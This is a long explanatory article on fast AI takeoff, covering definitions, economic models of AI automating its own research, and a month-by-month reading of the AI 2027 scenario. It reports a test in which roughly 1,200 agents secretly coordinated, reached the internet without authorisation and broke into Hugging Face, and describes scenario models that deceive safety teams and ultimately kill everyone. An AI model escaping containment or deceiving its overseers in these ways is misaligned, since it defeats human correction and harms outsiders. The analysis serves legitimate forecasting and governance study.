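# A fast AI takeoff: how it could unfold, and what governments, companies and households should do in the first months

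## What a fast AI takeoff is

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that roughly match people at intellectual work to systems that far exceed them. A takeoff is fast if this takes between a few months and about two years, which is too short for normal lawmaking or institutional reform. Most fast takeoff scenarios are driven by an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over more and more of the work of building better AI systems (*automated AI research*), and advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. A related term, *transformative AI*, means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Transformative AI does not require a fast takeoff, since it could arrive over several decades.

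Researchers disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a coherent path to an intelligence explosion, based on evidence they call preliminary and sometimes mixed. Their group includes academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that are trying to automate AI research. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) doubts that intelligence alone could bring rapid progress in the physical world, because even a very clever machine must wait for experiments to finish. Luuk accepts that purely digital work can go much faster. Others expect no takeoff at all. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that this group includes most people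 who do not worry about extinction from AI, and that they think AI will speed up research modestly or merely keep it from stagnating.

### What "fast" has meant

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "takeoff" itself. The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good (1966), who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, but his definition doesn't specify how fast it would happen, so it could take an afternoon or fifty years. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes Good as thinking it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth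 century, but no one did.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at practically everything. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, summarises his three speeds as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). A nine-month takeoff is moderate on this scale. "Fast" in the older literature often means something much quicker than it does in the present debate. For anyone who has to respond, though, the difference between days and months matters less than the difference between months and decades, because a legislature can do its ordinary work in decades but not in months or days.

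Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and the best-known defender of the fast view, gave a figure between Bostrom's "days" and "months". In a 2008 chapter that Luuk quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvement, once past a critical point, "reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less". Unlike Bostrom, he counts from this critical point, when each improvement leads to enough further improvement to keep the process going. AI may not reach that point at the same time as it reaches human-level ability.

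The economist Robin Hanson spent years arguing against Yudkowsky. In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, he said their key disagreement was over how *local* the change would be when it started, meaning whether one team would pull far ahead of everyone else or many teams and firms would improve together. Two people can agree on how many months a takeoff would take and still disagree completely about this.

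Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the gradualist position from Hanson to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build, so someone will build it earlier, and it will already change the world a great deal. His test for a slow takeoff uses only world economic output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if output doubles in one year without such a four-year doubling first.

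The word "slow" is a little misleading here. Output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, and by 100% to double in one. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) puts 100% growth at roughly 30 times the present rate, so a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would still involve four years of growth about six times as fast as today's, followed by even faster growth.

Chan and colleagues focus instead on the pace of AI progress. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses "advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". If AI research ran at ten times its present pace, for instance, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. An advantage of this definition is that people can use it without agreeing on what counts as human-level or superintelligent. But it requires a measure of "a year's worth of progress",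 and they concede in a note that a precise version of the term is tricky and remains to be worked out.

| Definition | What it measures | Where the clock starts and stops | What counts as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Machine intelligence | Starts at a machine better than any person; no stopping point | No figure |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Machine intelligence | From self-sustaining improvement to superintelligence | Weeks or less |
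| Bostrom, 2014 | Machine intelligence | From human level to superintelligence | Minutes to days |
| Christiano | World economic output | No AI milestone; compares two doublings | A one-year doubling with no complete four-year doubling before it |
| Chan and colleagues | Pace of AI progress | No fixed milestone; compares with the earlier pace | Years of progress in months or less |

Many writers also call fast takeoffs "hard" and slow ones "soft". These terms do not help much, since LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* entry counts self-improvement over years as soft, which would include a two-year takeoff.

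### Fast by one measure, slow by another

The odds of a fast takeoff depend on which tasks are used to measure it. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives odds for two measures, based on the same forecaster's beliefs. Both assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, arrives by 2100. The first measure is the time from when AI can readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it can do all of them. The forecaster gives about a 25% chance that this takes less than a year and about a 50% chance that it takes less than three. The second measure uses the same two percentages but counts only tasks in AI research and development. On that measure, the chance is about 10% for less than a year and about 30% for less than three.

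The forecaster's beliefs about the technology are the same for both odds. The odds differ because AI research probably gets automated earlier than the rest of the economy, so by the time AI can do a fifth of all cognitive work, it can already do more than a fifth of AI research, and progress is quicker from there. The gap between the odds is more interesting than the odds themselves, which are several years old and carry little weight now.

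The pace of economic growth can differ even more from the pace of technological progress. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. To use invented numbers, suppose the AI part makes up 1% of world output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. If total output starts at 100, it reaches about 106, 121, 172 and 367 after one, two, three and four years. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but total output more than doubles in the fourth year, after rising by only about 80% over the previous four years. By Christiano's test, this is a fast takeoff. It looks sudden because the AI part was for a long time too small to have a noticeable effect on the total.

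On the classic fast view, as Cotra describes it on Planned Obsolescence, AI systems that fully automate AI research become vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology such as batteries, spacecraft and industrial chemistry hardly improves. Only afterwards would the new systems start to produce technologies that people would have needed centuries to develop. Cotra's "slow" view has a similar feedback loop, but it also requires automating physical work, such as making the chips that AI runs on. That takes longer and causes visible changes along the way, though the world would still go from automated science to unrecognisable in a matter of years.

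A fast takeoff, as defined at the start, lasts months to about two years and is measured by what AI systems can do, so it could be well under way, or even over, before economic statistics showed anything unusual.

### How a model is trained, used and released

If the statistics come too late, an alternative is to watch the AI systems themselves, but this is hard because of how companies develop them.

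A handful of *frontier AI companies*, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make the most capable models. Making a model takes a great deal of *compute*, meaning specialised chips and time on them. A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called its *weights*. In the first stage of training, the company's computers process an enormous amount of text and gradually adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems or programming jobs, and training adjusts the weights according to whether the attempts succeed. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. The finished model is a set of files, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

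An AI company's staff usually start using a new model well before the public can, a stage called *internal deployment*. They test what the model can do and how it misbehaves, and use it to work on code, experiments and the next model. Chan and colleagues point out that a better model can be used in research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. If the company releases the model, it first adds safeguards and decides who may use it and for what. Most customers then use it over the internet while the weights stay on the company's machines, although some developers publish theirs. By then the company may well have a stronger model in training or in internal use.

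As a result, the public generally judges AI by models that are no longer the strongest. Governments are not necessarily better informed. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but coverage is uneven, and a company could automate much of its research without outsiders being able to tell.

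A lag of a few months between internal use and release is tolerable at the present pace. In a takeoff, the same lag would matter more. If a company uses each model internally for three months before release and its research speeds up tenfold, the lag would hide as much progress from the public as the company used to make in two and a half years.

Internal deployment also doesn't keep a model's effects inside the company. Chan and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test that about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were supposed to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The group cites this case, among others, when it warns of *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer correct,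 contain or shut down an AI system.

### The recognition date

Most people would therefore be unable to see a takeoff begin, so advice about "the first months" should count from the *recognition date* instead. This is the day a particular actor judges a takeoff likely enough to act on.

Different actors will recognise a takeoff at different times. If a takeoff begins inside one company in January and lasts a year, the company's researchers might notice in March that their work is going unusually fast. A government that hears from them, or that has inspectors at the company, might reach the same judgement in June, with seven months of the takeoff left. A family that relies on the news might reach it in September, with four months left.

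The recognition date rests on a judgement from incomplete evidence. An actor can make that judgement too late, or can respond to a takeoff that never happens and have to live with the consequences. Actors can reduce argument on the day by agreeing beforehand on a *trigger*, an observation that sets off a planned action. Not every definition of a takeoff can supply one. Christiano's test is clear and hard to manipulate, but it can't be used to distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one until world output has doubled, which is far too late to decide how to respond to the beginning. Measures of AI capability and the pace of research could give an earlier answer, but only to someone with access to the models or to honest figures about them.

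### Acting during a takeoff

Most writing about AI policy assumes there are years to prepare, but a government, company or household that starts on the date a fast takeoff is recognized won't have that long.

The obvious difference is that there would be less time to respond. Forethought gives the example of technological growth speeding up thirtyfold, in which case the world might have to deal with a century's worth of new technologies within just a few years. Governments tend to learn how to regulate a new technology by making rules, seeing them fail and fixing them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that there would probably not be time for this kind of trial and error, or for extended deliberation.

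Those who act only once a takeoff has begun know more in one respect, because it is no longer a hypothesis, but they have less time to check what they learn. A ministry that prepares years ahead can commission a study, wait for the results and commission another to check them. During a takeoff, its information may be out of date before it can use it. Suppose that careful testing of a model takes six weeks. If research is moving at ten times its present pace, the company will make more than a year's worth of today's progress in that time, and the ministry's report will be accurate but describe a model that the company no longer uses.

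A fast takeoff also limits who can respond. Chan and colleagues observe that new laws, institutions and physical protections often need years of work, so a country that waits for dangerous capabilities to appear before starting on them will not have them in time. Someone planning AI policy ten years ahead can consider what sort of agency should exist, but on the recognition date a government needs to know which agency already has the legal power to act, and whether its staff includes anyone who understands the problem and can start immediately. Households would similarly have to rely on the savings they have already put aside and the neighbours they already know.

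## How AI could speed up AI research, and what could hold it back

AI companies improve their models through research, and the models now do a growing share of it. Chan and colleagues describe the loop this could start. Suppose a company builds a model that can come up with ideas, write the code for experiments, run them and interpret the results. The company sets thousands of copies to work, and they find ways to train or run the next model with less computing. With the same chips, the company can then train a model that is better at research, run more copies of it, or both. Those copies build the model after that.

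AI already does some of the work of improving AI. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found better algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). But Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

If AI could do all of the research, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, according to Chan and colleagues, who allow for a factor of ten in either direction. The leading companies employ thousands. The group estimates that the chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. The estimate assumes that an expert-level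 model would cost no more to run than today's models, and it counts all the chips that OpenAI uses to run models, including those that serve customers.

### Why software can loop faster than chip-making

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines a feedback loop's *generation time* as the time one cycle takes, which is usually much shorter for software than for chips. Designing a successor to the machines that print the finest circuits on chips takes decades, while designing a better way to train models takes months. Improving a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions, can take seconds. Ord expects these very short loops to yield limited progress, because a model that kept redesigning its own scaffold would soon run out of useful changes unless the model itself also improved.

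*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out a slower loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue that a company can spend on chips and data. Most models of a fast takeoff leave this out and hold the number of chips constant, to test whether better software alone could keep the acceleration going. That test is demanding because a company would be unlikely to stop buying chips in the middle of a takeoff. Forethought estimates that the computing power behind leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Even if better software couldn't sustain the acceleration alone, it could still do so for as long as more chips kept arriving.

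### Diminishing returns

Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each improvement tends to take more work than the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which helped, but a company can only do it once. The loop of AI improving AI speeds up only if the research workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

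Economists capture this with a number called the *returns to research effort*, or r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing. If r = 1.5, each doubling of efficiency requires about 1.59 times as much effort as the one before. But once AI does all the research, each doubling also lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling then takes 79% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r = 0.8, each doubling requires 2.38 times as much effort as the one before. Even with twice the workforce, each doubling takes longer, so progress slows.

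If researchers lose nothing by working in parallel, the pace of progress is proportional to efficiency raised to the power (1 − 1/r). At r = 1.5 this power is one third, so a 1,000-fold rise in efficiency makes progress ten times faster. That rise takes about 3.9 times the initial doubling time, which is how long efficiency would take to double at the starting pace. The table shows how much the results depend on r, using Chan and colleagues' figure of 4.5 months for the initial doubling time.

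| r | Pace after a 16-fold efficiency gain | Efficiency gain needed for a tenfold pace | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Half the starting pace | Never gets there | – |
| 1 | Unchanged | Never gets there | – |
| 1.2 | 1.6 times the starting pace | 1,000,000-fold | 35 months |
| 1.5 | 2.5 times | 1,000-fold | 18 months |
| 1.9 | 3.7 times | About 130-fold | 12 months |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived from historical data on three areas of AI research. In the table, the low end of that range gives three years and the high end gives one. Chan and colleagues conclude that the pace would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation. In their supplement, they average the three areas and find that each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last, so nine doublings take about 17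 months.

This result depends on some generous assumptions. In the averaged figures, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6. Researchers normally duplicate some of each other's work, and in Tadepalli's model, as in the standard one Ord describes, doubling the workforce at most doubles progress. If doubling the workforce exactly doubles progress and r stays the same, the 17 months become about 23. Chan and colleagues also ignore any shortage of compute or data, and they hold r constant while efficiency rises about 500-fold. However, they make one cautious assumption, that progress starts at today's pace, although the arrival of millions of AI researchers would presumably speed it up from the first day.

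The estimates of r are uncertain. Their 90% intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three areas r could easily be below 1. They also come from years in which companies were buying far more chips, and some software improvements only help at scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, improves large training runs a great deal but small ones rather little. With a fixed number of chips, r would probably be lower than in the historical data. But most of the estimates leave out improvements from the later stages of training, and including them would raise r. The central estimates favour acceleration, but they are too uncertain for 1.5 years to be treated as a forecast.

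### Compute for experiments

Even millions of AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu ask to what extent extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments. A larger workforce might design experiments more carefully or try ideas on small models, so a shortage of chips would slow research without stopping it. But if every good idea eventually needs a test on a very large model, the extra researchers will mostly wait for the same machines.

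Whitfill and Wu collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so they could measure how far the companies shifted from staff to computing in response. They express this as an *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, researchers and computing can largely replace each other, but if it is below 1, each is of little use without more of the other.

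The estimate of how easily researchers can substitute for computing power depends on how computing power is measured. If it is measured as raw computing power, the elasticity is 2.58, so researchers can replace chips quite easily. If it is measured as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't help in that case, because they make the experiments and the largest models cheaper in the same proportion, so the company still can't run more near-frontier experiments.

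Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 data points, each for one company in one year. They had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues list a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same for ten years, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their result for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong if it changed a lot.

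Of all the constraints, this one seems most likely to stop the feedback loop altogether. If the pessimistic version is right, better software can produce an intelligence explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model only if human researchers alone could have produced one too, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Tadepalli separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per chip, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Treating the workforce as a single number, as above, implies that enough weak researchers could always match a strong one. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

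An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, the company has ever more labour for the tasks AI can already do, but research is held up by the tasks people still have to do. By Tadepalli's formula, if AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold, so the last few tasks matter a great deal. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks, with too little for each. An advantage of this approach is that it allows for an explosion while people still do some of the research, provided that their share shrinks fast enough.

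Tadepalli calculates separate returns for capability and efficiency, and both have to be above 1 for an explosion to occur. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, which don't account for any shortage of compute for experiments or training.

The capability figure may also be too high. It relies on the evaluation organisation METR's measure of how long a task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with a clear measure of success. Ord points out that this measure could rise without limit while a model still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. The remaining research tasks may require these abilities.

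### Data

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly made up for this by training models on their own attempts at problems. AI research suits this method because an AI agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the result is better. Biology suits it less well because checking a result may require a laboratory experiment.

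A shortage of data could therefore make the takeoff uneven without preventing it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms. AI could improve quickly at those skills and at other work whose answers are easy to check quickly, but slowly at messier work.

The acceleration could also be brief if AI can improve only some parts of the training process. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing, and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing. The total computing needed falls by about half, then stays there until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts", and one could look much like the start of an explosion.

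### Long training runs and slow experiments

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling of efficiency takes about two weeks. With training runs of three months or more, a company could keep that pace only if it improved existing models without retraining them from scratch, made training much faster, or made each new model a far bigger step than the last. All three are possible to some extent, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far they can go.

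Ord finds that such delays make infinite growth impossible, however much each round of improvement achieves. If each round takes at least some minimum time, there can only be so many in a year. The usual equations instead treat improvement as continuous, and in them progress that keeps accelerating soon becomes infinite. At r = 1.5, for instance, efficiency reaches infinity about two months after the pace of progress reaches ten times its starting level. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this literally.

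The pace of progress then depends on how much each round improves AI. Ord finds it plausible that each one improves AI by a roughly constant percentage. Progress would then accelerate as AI shortened the rounds, settle at a much faster but steady rate once they could get no shorter, and level off as AI approached some upper limit. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. Long training runs therefore limit how fast a takeoff could get, but it could still be far too fast for most institutions.

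To support the wider argument about waiting for experiments, Luuk simulated agents whose intelligence helps them choose which hypothesis to test but doesn't shorten the test. An agent that picks the best available hypothesis 90% of the time, and otherwise guesses, finishes 1.8 to 8.9 times faster than one that picks it 10% of the time. An agent that always picks the best hypothesis still needs 902 units of time when tests are slow, compared with 9.4 when each test is a hundred times faster.

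The limit on what intelligence can achieve follows largely from how Luuk defines intelligence. If it is a probability, nobody can be more than ten times as intelligent as an agent that scores 10%. A clever researcher can also invent a quicker test, which the simulation doesn't allow. Luuk's point is still strong for drugs or new materials, where the speed of a trial depends on physical processes in bodies or furnaces, but it is weaker for AI research, which is mostly digital.

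### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would already keep accelerating without any more chips or people. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Raising the index by one point through software takes roughly 15% more efficiency. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so they assume that 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. Each point therefore has to make research at least 15% more productive to supply the extra effort needed for the next one.

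They estimate that the gain so far has been about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so on these figures the loop does not sustain itself yet. They also think the gain per point has probably been rising, so an average since early 2025 would understate what the newest models contribute.

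The threshold depends on uncertain growth estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold. If that is right and everything else is unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. The threshold could also be higher than they calculate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each improvement takes more effort than Cunningham and colleagues assume, and the threshold should be higher.

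### The measurement that would settle most

Much of the disagreement is thus about how fast efficiency is improving in the most capable models. Tadepalli finds that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing everything else in the model would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations where efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its plausible range, and in 85% of those where it is in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, partly because only the AI companies know how much computing power they have used to train their models since 2024.

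The rate of efficiency growth is hard to interpret without knowing how much research effort went into it. A tenfold gain in a year would be a very promising sign for the feedback loop if research effort tripled, but unremarkable if effort also grew tenfold. A company would have to report both figures for the same period, and separate AI labour from the chips used for experiments. Ord warns that even then, acceleration over a limited period can't prove that it will continue, so he would also have companies report how long each round of training takes.

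OpenAI's 100-fold increase is a chance to test whether more AI labour can speed up research despite the bottlenecks. If efficiency begins to double much faster than every 4.5 months, while the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, it can. If AI labour keeps multiplying but efficiency still doubles at the old rate, something else is holding research back, and adding more AI researchers won't start a takeoff until someone fixes it.

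## How the first year of a takeoff could unfold

Nobody has seen a fast takeoff, so any account of its first year has to rely on scenarios. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best known, a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI models to build better ones. A story this detailed is unlikely to come true as written. Co-author Eli Lifland argues in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague predictions are more likely to be true, but that working through specific ones is still valuable. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the story roughly follows the timeline the group considered single most likely, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

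The speed-ups in the table compare OpenBrain's progress on algorithms with what it would achieve without AI.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain has | Progress on algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, which codes well under close management | 1.5 times as fast |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top experts at running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, which codes better than any person | 4 times |
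| August 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 that do most of the research | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person | 50 times |

Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. If algorithms improved four times as fast, overall progress would therefore only about double in pace.

### How the scenario has held up

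The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress during 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. But the best score on a well-known coding test by mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the 85% the group had expected.

The 65% is an average. Progress on the measure that matters most for a takeoff, how much AI speeds up research, scored only 17%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a co-author attributes this mostly to the group having lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the period. The miss is still serious, because the loop depends on how much AI contributes to research.

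By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise may be because they no longer graded the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025. They also conceded that the scenario was clearly wrong to predict that China would begin merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human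 researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI.

In August, the probability of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive of the group's models. Lifland's median date for an easier milestone, an AI that can replace a company's software engineers, was January 2030. The dates are not very reliable if one report can move a forecast by more than two years.

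Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* presents evidence of slower progress. In OpenAI's own work, the length of real tasks that its models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicts. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so both findings could be right. Even if task length grows slowly, AI could speed up research by doing many short tasks.

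The order of events in the scenario is more useful than its dates. The sequence below counts the scenario's January 2027 as month 0. Over the next eight months, research speeds up from three times its normal pace to fifty times. The same increase would take about a year at 65% of the scenario's pace and about nine months at 90%. Each step is labelled *measured* if someone has already observed it, *modelled* if it comes from a calculation, or *guessed* if it rests on judgement. A modelled number can still be unreliable. Kokotajlo and colleagues, for example, call their fourfold speed-up an "uncertain best guess".

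### Months 0–3

Inside the leading company, AI is already speeding up research (measured, if METR's findings about Anthropic are correct). Researchers spend their days managing teams of AI agents (guessed). By the third month, the company runs 200,000 copies of an AI model, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed (modelled). People still decide which experiments are worth running, because it is harder to train AI to make this judgement than to code (guessed).

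The company doesn't release its best model, partly because the model could be dangerous and partly because it is useful for research (guessed). In the scenario, about 200 employees and 50 officials know what it can do. Chinese spies also know, and China steals the model's weights in the second month (guessed). The US president has just added security requirements to the company's defence contract, but too late to prevent the theft.

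The public mostly sees AI companies' revenue grow. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (measured). Such growth shows that customers want AI, but revenue would grow in much the same way without a takeoff. People might also notice more computer failures (guessed). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, describes a rise in such failures in mid-November 2026, most of which came with assurances that there had been no attack. The official explanations, which outsiders can't easily check, were that AI had overloaded the system or that a hurried security fix had crashed it.

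Very little changes in the physical economy, though this is a guess. Any data centres that open in these months are ones that companies started building long before.

### Months 3–6

The company now trains its AI on the skills it lacks, such as choosing experiments and working in large groups. Most human researchers can no longer contribute much, though this is a guess. When they suggest an idea, the AI often replies with a report showing that it tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising.

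Supervision gets harder at the same time. People need several days to check what the AI does in one day (this is a guess). In the scenario, the safety team sees fewer lies as training goes on, but can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

The president has seen a briefing on the new model, but most politicians, officials and academics still underestimate the pace (guessed). Allied governments know less. In the scenario, OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the British government learns nothing. Few people have lost their jobs yet, because the public can't use the models that would cause job losses (guessed). Companies order more chips and look for more electricity, though little of either arrives within three months (guessed).

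### Months 6–12

Competitors release models about as good as the leader's model from six months earlier, and the leader responds by releasing a small, cheap version of its current model (guessed). Companies almost stop hiring new programmers (guessed). Everyone can tell something big is happening, but people disagree about what it is.

Inside the company, research reaches 25 times its normal pace in the eighth month and 50 times in the ninth, when algorithms advance by about a year's worth of progress every week (modelled). The company has 300,000 copies of its best model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. They can't speed research up further because there aren't enough chips for their experiments. This is probably the least reliable part of the sequence. The group has since added retraining time to its calculations and now considers very fast takeoffs less likely.

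Although the company first briefs the White House in the second month (a guess), officials there do not understand what is happening until the eighth. By then they fear that China will catch up and are reluctant to slow anything down.

The story then splits into two endings, which the group wrote from roughly the same premises. In the first, the company keeps racing ahead with an AI that is deceiving it, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the second, more hopeful ending, the company slows down and regains control. The first nine months are compatible with either ending.

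The first large changes in the physical economy would probably come from AI systems designing experiments and products and directing human workers to run the experiments and build and test the products (guessed). Forethought says today's general-purpose robots are about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person", and people would have to help build the first good ones. It therefore expects robot-run industry to start fairly gradually, even if it later grows very fast.

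### A century in a decade

Forethought also argues that AI able to match human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress within ten. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The effort AI can supply grows at least 25-fold a year, because companies run about 2.5 times as much computing and get about ten times as much work out of each unit of it. This growth adds little to the total while AI does only a small part of the world's research, but once AI does as much as people do, total effort would grow at roughly AI's rate.

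Making a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the decade's end, after allowing for harder problems and duplicated work. Forethought rounds this up to 1,000 and multiplies it by ten, because research also needs laboratories and slow experiments. Even in its conservative case, where training runs stop growing and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement, research effort grows ten-million-fold, which is a thousand times the 10,000-fold increase needed.

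The margin may be smaller than it looks, because the factor of ten for physical experiments is a guess and extra thinking may not make up for a shortage of them. Forethought replies that AI could plan experiments much better and reuse old data, and that average progress doesn't depend on the slowest fields. There could be a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science and simulation moved fast enough. That may be true, but such a century would lack many of the kinds of advances that changed ordinary people's lives in the last one, such as antibiotics. The argument is stronger as a warning about how many new things governments would have to deal with than as a forecast of how people would live.

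### What moves at software speed

Mathematics can move fastest because a computer can check a proof without an experiment. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. AI research is also mostly digital, though it needs chips.

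Cyberattacks are entirely digital. In the scenario, Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but the company can run thousands of copies at once. AI can find a weakness and write the fix just as quickly, but defence is only partly digital. A hospital still has to test the fix and install it without shutting down machines that patients need, and rushing this can cause other failures.

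It is less certain that persuasion belongs here. AI can write a different message for each of a million people in minutes, but people may take much longer to change their minds, or may never do so. Second Thoughts quotes one of the scenario's authors acknowledging that "AI propaganda hasn’t been as effective as feared".

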